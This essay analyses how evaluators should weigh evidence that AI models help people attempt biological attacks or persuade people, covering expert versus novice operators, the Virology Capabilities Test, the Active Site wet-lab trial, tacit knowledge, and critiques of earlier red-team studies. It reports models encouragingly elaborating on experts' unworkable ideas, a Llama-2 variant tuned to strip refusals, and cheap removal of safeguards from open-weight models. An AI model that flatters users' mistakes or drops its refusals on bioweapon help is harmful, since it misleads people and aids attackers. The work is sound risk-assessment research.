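P(success) = [a + (1 − a)c]⁵

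If a project requires five correct decisions and an AI system gets each one right 60% of the time, an expert who catches 90% of the system's errors will get each decision right 96% of the time and complete the project about 82% of the time. A novice who catches 20% of the errors will get each decision right 68% of the time and complete the project only about 15% of the time. Using the expert's result to predict the novice's would overstate the novice's chance of success more than fivefold.

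Suppose the system is right 95% of the time. The novice reaches 96% per decision and succeeds about 82% of the time, while the expert reaches about 98%. The difference has nearly disappeared because the expert has few errors left to catch. The discount for expertise therefore shrinks as the system's accuracy rises, and a discount right for one model may be far too large for its successor.

Longer projects partly restore the case for discounting demonstrations by expert operators. If a project takes twenty decisions and the system is right on 95% of them, the expert succeeds about 90% of the time and the novice about 44%.

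All these figures are invented, and 90% may be too generous to the experts. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists with access to its models worked faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than biologists who had only the internet. Yet every protocol contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that when an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often elaborated on it encouragingly. An expert in that position is not correcting the model's errors and may be having their own reinforced. In a protocol with fifty decisions, even a 96% success rate on each would give only a 13% chance of getting them all right.

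### The Virology Capabilities Test

How large the discount should be today depends on how accurate current systems are. In biology, the most widely cited measure is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the set of 322 questions that James Zhang describes. SecureBio, a Massachusetts non-profit, developed it to measure the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory, especially for working out why an experiment has failed. The questions cover methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, but leave out openly hazardous material. Some include images, and each presents several statements from which the test-taker must select all the correct ones.

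| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with the internet only | 22.2% |
| Novices with AI models from 2025 | 27.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |

The first three scores come from the study by Zhang and colleagues, the fourth from SecureBio, and the last from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Hindustan Times gives a higher range for the latest models, 55% to 61%, but doesn't name them or the version of the test. SecureBio also runs a version without images, which might explain the difference. Both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every specialist who had taken the test.

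The scoring makes the gaps look larger than they are. Suppose a question has five statements and a test-taker judges each one independently. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly would get the whole question right 22% of the time, which is roughly the experts' score. Someone who judges 88% correctly would score about 54%, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The model is better than the experts on this test, but scoring more than twice as high does not mean it knows twice as much.

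These scores partly support and partly weaken the objection about expert operators. A score of 54% is closer to the inaccurate system in the calculation above than to the accurate one, so an operator would have many errors to catch. But virologists who score 22% on their own are unlikely to catch 90% of the model's errors on questions like these, even though recognising a mistake is often easier than finding the right answer. On problems this hard, the expert's advantage over the novice may be smaller than critics assume. Experts probably help more with ordinary laboratory decisions, which the test was not designed to measure.

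### Replacing the expert with a novice

Testers can check how much a result depends on expertise by giving the model to people who have none. Zhang and colleagues did this with 57 participants in two groups. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did long computing tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it. Participants with AI could choose among several leading models of 2025. Participants without AI could search the internet but could not use language models or Google's AI summaries.

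The eight task sets differed in kind and in the time allowed:

- Four sets asked about practical laboratory work: the VCT, two similar SecureBio tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, and LAB-Bench. Participants had up to an hour and a half per question.
- Two sets asked very hard questions that needed short written answers, with up to four hours for each question from Humanity's Last Exam and six for each from World Class Biology.
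- Two sets required programming or several linked steps of biological design, with limits of five and 13 hours.

Novices with AI did better than the controls on seven of the eight sets. The confidence interval for the overall gain of 4.16 times is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of answers that were right. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a large gain, but novices with AI got most answers wrong.

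On the eighth set, a long virology task, the controls scored 58% and the novices with AI 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the research paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the AI's advantage, because no one needed its help to find the right source. If so, some of the gain on the other sets may have come from help finding information, which matters less for an attacker who already knows the literature.

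The novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take up to 90 minutes on the same kind of question. Only ten people answered the written questions, and some participants had experience in testing language models. The result shows that people without biology training can reach high scores with AI, but not that they would outperform experts given the same time.

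Systems working alone often did better than the novices using them, which is the most awkward finding for the critics. On the molecular biology test, the best system scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 61% and 42%. Novices with AI beat the best system on Humanity's Last Exam, by 28% to 21%, but this exception is doubtful because a few participants had found questions from that exam online.

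Real operators can replace a system's right answers with wrong ones, which the error-catching model above doesn't account for. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and a novice catches 20% of its errors but also overrules 10% of its right answers. The novice would get all five decisions right about 48% of the time, compared with 77% for the system alone. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which fits this explanation. Some novices may also have asked poor questions and so never received the better answers.

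An attacker may not need expertise to get most of what a model can offer on written questions, because copying the answer is often enough and inexperienced users can learn to do that. But when novices with AI reported complete confidence in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Such mistakes matter more in a project than in an exam, where each affects only one question, because a single mistake in a project can make all the later work useless.

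### Whether novices are the right attackers to study

Another criticism is that novices are the wrong attackers to worry about. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might have a better chance of gaining from AI. Someone who can already do most of the work may lack only a few pieces of knowledge, and a model that supplies them could let the project succeed, while a novice given the same help would still lack the rest. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who reviewed the transcripts for The New York Times, said that experienced people often struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon, and that the chatbots' logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans.

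History gives this view some support. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 on a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory. Trained scientists also worked on biological weapons for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but those weapons failed. It is impossible to know whether AI would have fixed what went wrong, but trained scientists like these are closer to success than beginners are.

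Recent cases provide weak support for the same conclusion. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic that September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The research may not have had a hostile purpose, and Anthropic could report only the cases it noticed, so we cannot infer from these five how often novices attempt such research. The New York Times also reported that police in Gujarat, India, had arrested a physician accused of trying to extract the poison ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. An investigator said the physician had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI search. OpenAI replied that the information he sought was already available online. If the accusation is true, the case involves someone with scientific training who was not a weapons specialist,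 and who therefore falls between the two groups that testers usually study.

The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose people without biological training outnumber specialists by a thousand to one, and the same tiny share of each group would attempt an attack. Specialists would then carry out as many successful attacks as novices only if each attempt by a specialist were a thousand times as likely to succeed.

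Whether that is plausible depends on how difficult the attack is. If the system is right 60% of the time, the expert in the earlier calculation is less than six times as likely as the novice to complete a project of five decisions, so novices would carry out nearly all successful attacks. Over twenty decisions, the expert is almost a thousand times as likely to succeed, and each group would carry out about half of the successful attacks. Over thirty, specialists would carry out most of them. If the system is right 95% of the time, the expert's advantage over twenty decisions falls to about twofold, and novices would again carry out most successful attacks. The calculation ignores the size of attacks and leaves out equipment, materials and hands-on skill, all of which favour specialists. But it shows why both sides can be right about different models and weapons.

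The two sides also disagree about what a test is for. Experts can use a model that still makes many mistakes, so they should benefit before novices do. A developer that waits for novices to succeed may by then have been helping skilled people for years. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to pre-release versions. The model tended to discuss dangerous subjects at a conceptual level and withhold practical detail. SecureBio thought this probably limited how much the model could help novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from advice about research direction and likely obstacles. Two months later, it reported "meaningful expert uplift" from GPT-5.6 Sol, although people still had to make up for the model's weaknesses in judgement.

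SecureBio's statement about uplift rests on the judgement of its own experts, who did not do the same work without the model for comparison. Joe Torres, who helped run the 2026 laboratory trial with 153 novices, told Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI has the most effect when used by experienced laboratory scientists or by "AI power users", people who are especially good at getting results from models. The claim that partly skilled people gain the most is plausible but has little direct evidence so far.

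### Which operator each threat model calls for

An operator's expertise is a reason to discount a demonstration only if it exceeds that of the attacker in the threat model. James Zhang compared developers' safety policies and found that they differ widely on who that attacker is. For biological and similar weapons, Amazon's policy refers to a non-expert in the subject. Anthropic's includes people with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and, for novel weapons, teams with expert support. Microsoft's covers people with a scientific education and experts with doctorates. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe an attacker, so nobody can say whether a tester was too skilled to represent one.

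Sources also differ on what "novice" means. OpenAI's policy uses it for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Zhang and colleagues gave their virology questions mostly to people with no such background. Their result could therefore understate the risk OpenAI has in mind, and a result from professional virologists could overstate it.

The right operators to represent an attacker with no scientific training are people like the ten in that study, provided they first get enough practice with AI to use it well. James Zhang's classification separates skill with AI from knowledge of the subject because an attacker may have a lot of one and little of the other. A demonstration by experts shows at most what such an attacker might achieve if the model became accurate enough to need no correction, and it deserves a large discount while the model makes frequent mistakes.

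If the attacker of concern has a science degree but no weapons experience, suitable operators would be science graduates or early-career researchers working outside their speciality. They fit several of the published policies better than film graduates or senior virologists do. A moderate discount on expert results seems reasonable here, because a trained scientist will catch some errors and miss others.

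When the threat being assessed is an expert-backed team or a state programme, specialists are the right people to operate the model, and their expertise is no reason to discount the results. But it is hard to tell how much the model added, because specialists could do much of the work without it. Experts also differ so much that comparing two small groups can mislead. A better design has each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, with half starting with AI in case the order matters.

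Cyber attacks need a different kind of operator. Amazon's policy describes someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and the policy of Magic, an AI company, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. When an agent chooses and carries out its own steps, as the models did on the UK institute's simulated networks, the person running it may contribute little beyond the goal and the set-up. The discount for the operator's expertise should then be small, unless building the set-up required skills the attacker lacks.

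## Text output and physical execution

Making a biological weapon requires handling living material in a laboratory, which a language model cannot do. Critics therefore say that a model that writes a correct plan, or scores well on questions about laboratory work, has helped with only the easiest part of an attack. The attacker still needs practical laboratory skill, equipment, materials and time to test the product repeatedly.

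A critic can accept that the model's answers are accurate and that an attacker could get them, but still doubt that the attacker could act on them. This objection is strongest in biology, where researchers have also tested it directly by having novices do laboratory work with and without AI.

### What instructions leave out

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that a model can find obscure facts and connect ideas across disciplines faster than any literature search, but argues that most of the later work is physical. Even measuring tiny volumes of liquid takes somatic tacit knowledge, a physical feel for speed and position that scientists acquire through practice. Biological materials also spoil, at rates that differ between organisms and may not be published. Equipment breaks or drifts out of adjustment, and a secret laboratory cannot safely call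 a repair technician. Every stage needs checking, and someone who skips the checks may discover a fault only three stages later.

An attacker who wants something worse than a known pathogen has a harder task, because a modified organism can fail for reasons that aren't apparent from its design. Olvera argues that AI can't predict these failures, because the data it would need don't exist until somebody does the experiments.

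Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, takes a similar view of the whole route to an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she calls getting information from a model "one small step on what would be a long pathway." The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She does not think access to capable models is much of an obstacle, and her team found that removing safeguards from open-weight models was cheap and easy. In her account, the remaining protection comes mostly from the later stages, some of which governments and companies can make harder, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

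Better models will not affect all these obstacles equally. However good a model is, its answers cannot supply a freezer or a restricted ingredient. Hindustan Times notes that knowing why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix the next one, is an essential skill that a textbook alone can't teach. But a model, unlike a textbook, can respond to a description or photograph of a particular failure. Grouping troubleshooting with missing equipment therefore overstates how long the barrier is likely to last.

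### The arithmetic of a chain

If a project has n steps, all of them have to work, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, then:

P(project succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Olvera assumes seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the project succeeds 0.8% of the time. The table shows what happens when AI or more attempts improve the odds. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities for a real weapon.

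| Seven steps | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| Every step at 50%, one try each | 0.8% |
| One step raised to 100%, the rest at 50% | 1.6% |
| Three steps raised to 90%, the rest at 50% | 4.6% |
| Every step raised to 70% | 8.2% |
| Every step at 50%, up to three tries each | 39% |
| Every step at 70%, up to three tries each | 83% |

Olvera concludes that help with some of the steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. This is clearly right when the model helps with one step, since even perfect help there only doubles a very small chance of success. It is less clearly right when the model helps a little with every step, because raising each of the seven steps from 50% to 70% multiplies the overall chance by 1.4 seven times, making it more than ten times as large.

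A single difficult step can make an attack unlikely to succeed, however much the model helps with the others. If the attacker has only a 1% chance of obtaining an essential material, the project has at most a 1% chance of success. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when they can name a specific step that AI doesn't help with and that few attackers could complete.

Retries matter even more than help from AI. With up to three tries at each step, the unaided attacker's chance of success rises from 0.8% to 39%. But the attacker can retry a step only after learning that it failed. If faults show up only at the end, the attacker must repeat the whole project, and three complete attempts give only a 2.3% chance of success. This is why critics put so much emphasis on testing, and why a model that could identify the failed step would help a novice far more than one that only wrote the initial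 instructions.

Olvera's conclusion does not apply to attackers with "very substantial resources", who could retry many times. The table shows how much this exception covers.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, because the same person carries them all out. Suppose that one novice in ten is gifted and completes each step 90% of the time, while the others manage about 46%. The average for each step is still 50%, but about 5% of novices would complete all seven steps, more than six times as many as the simple calculation predicts, and nearly all of them would be gifted. Multiplying average success rates can therefore make a project look safer than it is when ability varies widely.

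### The Active Site trial

The calculation cannot show whether AI helps with any physical steps, or with how many. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the best evidence, a randomised trial with 153 novices. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, gives a plainer account in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025 they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

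Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors decided whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, out of five tasks in total: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

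| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it finished the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference.

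The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 stages and recorded how far each person got. At 21 of the 22 stages, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached that point. This count overstates the evidence, because the stages of a task come in order and a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead. But the result fits the idea that AI helped people begin tasks they would otherwise not have attempted. A statistical model of this progress put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

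Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution. The interval also includes the possibility that AI made success slightly less likely. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, much smaller than the gains novices made on written questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues, although the two studies measured different things.

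The results also show the dependence between steps. Nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. If success at DNA assembly had been unrelated to success at virus production, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the control group would have completed the core sequence. The actual rate was about twice as high in the AI group and three times as high in the control group. Luck may explain part of the difference, since only nine people finished, but the pattern is what one would expect if a few able people did well at everything.

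Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This supports the critics' view that text is a poor way to teach manual work. It also suggests that some of the know-how they call tacit is already available in free videos, even to people who don't use AI.

### What the null result excludes

The trial's most direct estimate is that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish the core sequence as people without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site explains that when only about 6% of people finish, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially.

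The trial does rule out a large absolute gain. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, so we can reject the idea that mid-2025 AI models would let, say, a quarter of novices complete this work in eight weeks.

Many specialists had expected a similar result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who did not yet know the results.

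| Forecasters (median) | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 27% | 12% |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but the trial is weaker evidence that they were wrong about the relative effect of AI. A rise from 12% to 27% is a factor of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval. The virologists' absolute forecasts were the least accurate, but they expected AI to multiply success by only about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42.

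After learning the results, most forecasters kept or lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. They also predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish if the trial were repeated with new models in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

The trial had too little power to rule out smaller effects. Its designers had assumed that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% of people to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

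The earlier calculation for null results applies to these figures. A trial like this would miss a doubling of a novice's odds 64% of the time, and it would correctly find no effect about 95% of the time if AI had none. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.67, so someone who starts with a 10% probability that AI doubles the odds would lower it only to about 7%. For a tripling, the ratio is 0.28, and the same 10% would fall to about 3%. The actual counts are slightly stronger evidence against a large gain than these ratios imply, because the AI group did worse than the control group.

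Some of the trial's conditions also made the task easier than a real attack, and others made it harder. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and used a virus that is easier to make than influenza. But a real attacker would have had more than eight weeks and could have asked other people for help or studied in the evenings, which the rules forbade. Many of these differences affect both groups alike, so they matter more for estimating how often anyone would succeed than for estimating how much AI would help.

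Participants' skill with AI affects the results of only the group given access to it. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although showing the model a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. The co-author also says it is still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but heavy users were not necessarily skilled users, and few participants had time to become experts.

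Other studies of hands-on laboratory work are rare, and they have been small, short or both. In one pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a roughly three-day task. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

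If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that favourable to AI about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the study does not show what either group could have done alone. Its observations of how participants used AI are more useful than its counts. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid that mistake, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

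### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many readers took the Active Site result as confirmation that hands-on skill is the main barrier, and the detailed records seemed to support them. In the DNA assembly task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the researchers coded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. If the other 44 had the right materials, they would seem to have failed for lack of hands-on skill.

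In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their notebooks. They found that many participants whom the trial had coded as correct had requested several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. In their last attempts, only 29 of the 60 had used a combination and a method that could have worked.

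Of the 65 people in the AI group who failed the task, 17 never requested materials, 31 used a combination or method that could not have worked, and 17 made workable choices but still failed. Wrong choices therefore account for almost twice as many failures as the hands-on stage. Someone can choose the materials entirely on a computer, and a model ought to be useful for this, but the models often gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

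This changes what the null result implies about the future, because developers can fix bad advice. Better models would have made little difference if manual skill had caused most of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that developers have largely fixed the bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer made the consequential mistakes that 2025 models had made on these decisions. They also coped much better with badly written questions, which matters because novices often don't know how to write good ones.

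Of the 29 people who made workable choices, 12 succeeded. That rate of 41% is roughly double the 21% that the original coding implies, but it may overstate the rate that everyone would reach with good advice. The trial randomized who had access to AI but not who made workable choices. The 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, which would also have helped them at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed anyway.

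If the other 31 would also have succeeded 41% of the time, better advice would have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25, or a third of the AI group. If none of them would have succeeded, the number would have stayed at 12. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but these records don't contain enough information to narrow the range.

Classifying people by their last attempt could also put a few in the wrong group. Somebody who began with the right materials, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen badly, although their original problem was manual technique. The reanalysis gives no matching count for the control group, so it can't show whether the models made people's choices better or worse than an internet search did.

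The reanalysis is good evidence that the trial underestimates what novices could do with the models of 2026, but it doesn't measure by how much. Measuring that would take a new trial, because novices still have to carry out a correct recommendation, and 17 of the 29 people who had workable choices failed.

### How high the tacit-knowledge barrier is

SecureBio researchers have also attacked the barrier itself. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They distinguish three kinds:

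- Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is the muscle memory that comes from practice.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members each know part of the work.

Jia and colleagues think muscle memory is among the easiest laboratory skills to acquire without a teacher, though it sounds like the hardest. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest routes to misuse do not require it.

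Some argue that basic skills are common, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering living systems. But most of these people had teachers, colleagues and a working laboratory. Their success shows that ordinary people can learn the skills, but it is weaker evidence that someone could learn them alone and in secret.

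The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point, and it partly supports each side. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks, with no instructor and no AI. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cell health by eye. However, only 12% of the control group produced the virus, and fewer than 7% completed the core sequence.

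The two sides disagree partly because they describe different projects. Jia and colleagues ask whether a non-expert could follow laboratory protocols for producing a pathogen. Olvera's chain also includes finding the materials, keeping the product stable, testing it and deploying it. Jia and colleagues may be right that a determined beginner could learn the laboratory work, and Olvera may also be right that most such beginners would fail at another step.

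Olvera's case is therefore strongest on the obstacles that the trial left out. Participants did not have to obtain restricted materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and nobody has run a public experiment in which novices do. Better advice has not removed those obstacles. Treating manual skill as mysterious is the weakest part of the case, because the trial shows that untrained people can acquire a good deal of it within two months.

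A model's correct written answer should be heavily discounted as evidence that an isolated novice could build a biological weapon, because the novice lacks judgement, materials and equipment. The discount for missing judgement should shrink as models get better at troubleshooting, but the discount for missing materials and equipment should not. Much of the discount does not apply to an attacker who already works in a laboratory.

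### Where text or code is itself the act

The objection often does not apply outside biology. An AI agent that breaks into a computer network has already carried out the attack, and a fraudulent message takes effect when the victim reads and believes it. In these fields, a tester can measure the harmful effect, or a harmless version of it, without guessing whether someone could carry out the instructions.

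Persuasion is the clearest example. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again.

The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it by a further 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

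Another experiment measured behaviour by having professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and an AI system each try, by text, to persuade people to give real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. The objection that the model "only produced text" is true here but gives no reason to discount the result, because the text persuaded people to donate without anyone having to carry out instructions in a laboratory.

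Other objections still apply. The people in the study had agreed to a conversation, whereas the target of a scam can ignore the message. The charity was genuine, and people may be more suspicious of a stranger who wants money for himself. The canvassers also had to type, which may not be how they work best.

The AI's advantage also depended on how fast and how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The result therefore applies most directly to email, messaging apps and online chat, where a fraudster can send long replies at once, and much less to phone calls or doorstep conversations.

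Some crimes that begin with text have later stages that text cannot complete. A fraudster who has deceived a victim still needs a way to receive the money and keep it. Persuasion experiments leave out that stage, just as the Active Site trial left out the purchase of materials, and a critic can reasonably ask how often real frauds fail at that stage.

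## Missing comparisons, selected examples and unrepeated results

The persuasion experiments compared AI with skilled people over thousands of conversations. Some of the best-known claims about AI and biological weapons rest on much weaker evidence, in which critics have found four faults. A study without a control group cannot show what the AI added. If researchers publish only their most striking cases, readers cannot tell how often such cases occur. A study with too few participants cannot distinguish a real effect from chance. If a developer keeps its methods secret, outsiders cannot check its tests for these problems.

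Missing control groups and hand-picked cases usually make a model look more dangerous than it is. A small sample can just as easily hide a real effect, and secrecy can keep others from finding errors, whether they understate or overstate the danger.

### The 2023 dispute

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a classroom exercise in which three groups of three or four students spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The students had no relevant technical background, though they had heard experts discuss biological risks. The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic and outlined ways of obtaining them.

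In the study by Soice and colleagues, every group had chatbots, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is impossible to say how much the chatbots contributed. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the work was a classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment with detailed records. Policy papers that cited it were less careful, and some treated it as evidence that chatbots would let more people commit bioterrorism.

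That October, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger exercise by some of the same researchers. Participants pretended to be malicious and tried to find out how to obtain the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. They questioned two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama-2-70B, an ordinary one and a "Spicy" one that the researchers had tuned to remove its refusals. The ordinary version usually refused, while the Spicy version gave some participants nearly all the key information but also wasted their time with invented facts.

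This study compared a model with safeguards to one without them. The comparison is good evidence that tuning can remove a model's refusals. It provides little evidence about whether the Spicy model helped more than the internet would have, because no group worked with the internet alone. The researchers drew up their checklist of key information from published sources, so an expert could clearly find that information without AI, but nobody tested whether the participants could.

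The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn attacked both studies that autumn in the essay *Propaganda or Science*. It traces every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI about when developers should withhold model weights. The essay sets two conditions for evidence that open models are dangerous. The model must provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and a lack of that information must be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. According to the essay, none of the citations met both conditions. Some led to statements by Anthropic about its own red-teaming, which gave conclusions without data, and others led back to the classroom exercise.

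The essay's most serious charge is that almost none of this research could have led to the conclusion that open models were safe. Non-experts who question a chatbot for an hour will learn something alarming whether or not they could have found it with a search engine. The result is about equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

A co-author of the Llama study replied in the public discussion of the essay. They agreed that a group using only Google would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. They also agreed that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but maintained that future open models would, because they would make fewer mistakes and act as cheap expert tutors.

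A forecast like that may be right, but an experiment with Llama-2 does little to support it. The author accepted that the team could perhaps have made the same argument without the experiment, but said that a demonstration made the point clearer to policymakers. A demonstration used that way illustrates an argument and should not count as separate evidence for it.

The forecast also requires a comparison showing how much harder an attack would be without AI. It isn't enough to claim that AI makes information easier to use. *Propaganda or Science* imagines a world in which nobody invented good internet search until 2020. Researchers there could have warned, in almost the same words, that search engines let people find dangerous facts without reading through printed journals. They would have been right about the convenience, but few people would have thought it a sufficient reason to ban search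 engines.

### Two controlled studies in early 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, RAND researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared teams with and without access to language models from the summer of 2023. They formed 12 teams of three, most of which included someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name.

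Specialists in biology and security scored each plan for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the two kinds of score using the geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that a strong plan for releasing an agent could not make up for unworkable biology.

| Teams | Average score |
|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 |
| Model A and internet (4 teams) | 3.64 |
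| Model B and internet (4 teams) | 2.96 |
| Little knowledge of biology or AI, with a model (2 extra teams) | 1.69 |
| Skilled at bypassing safeguards, with Model B (1 extra team) | 5.24 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The published scores imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. That is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with the rise of about four points needed to make the average plan likely to succeed.

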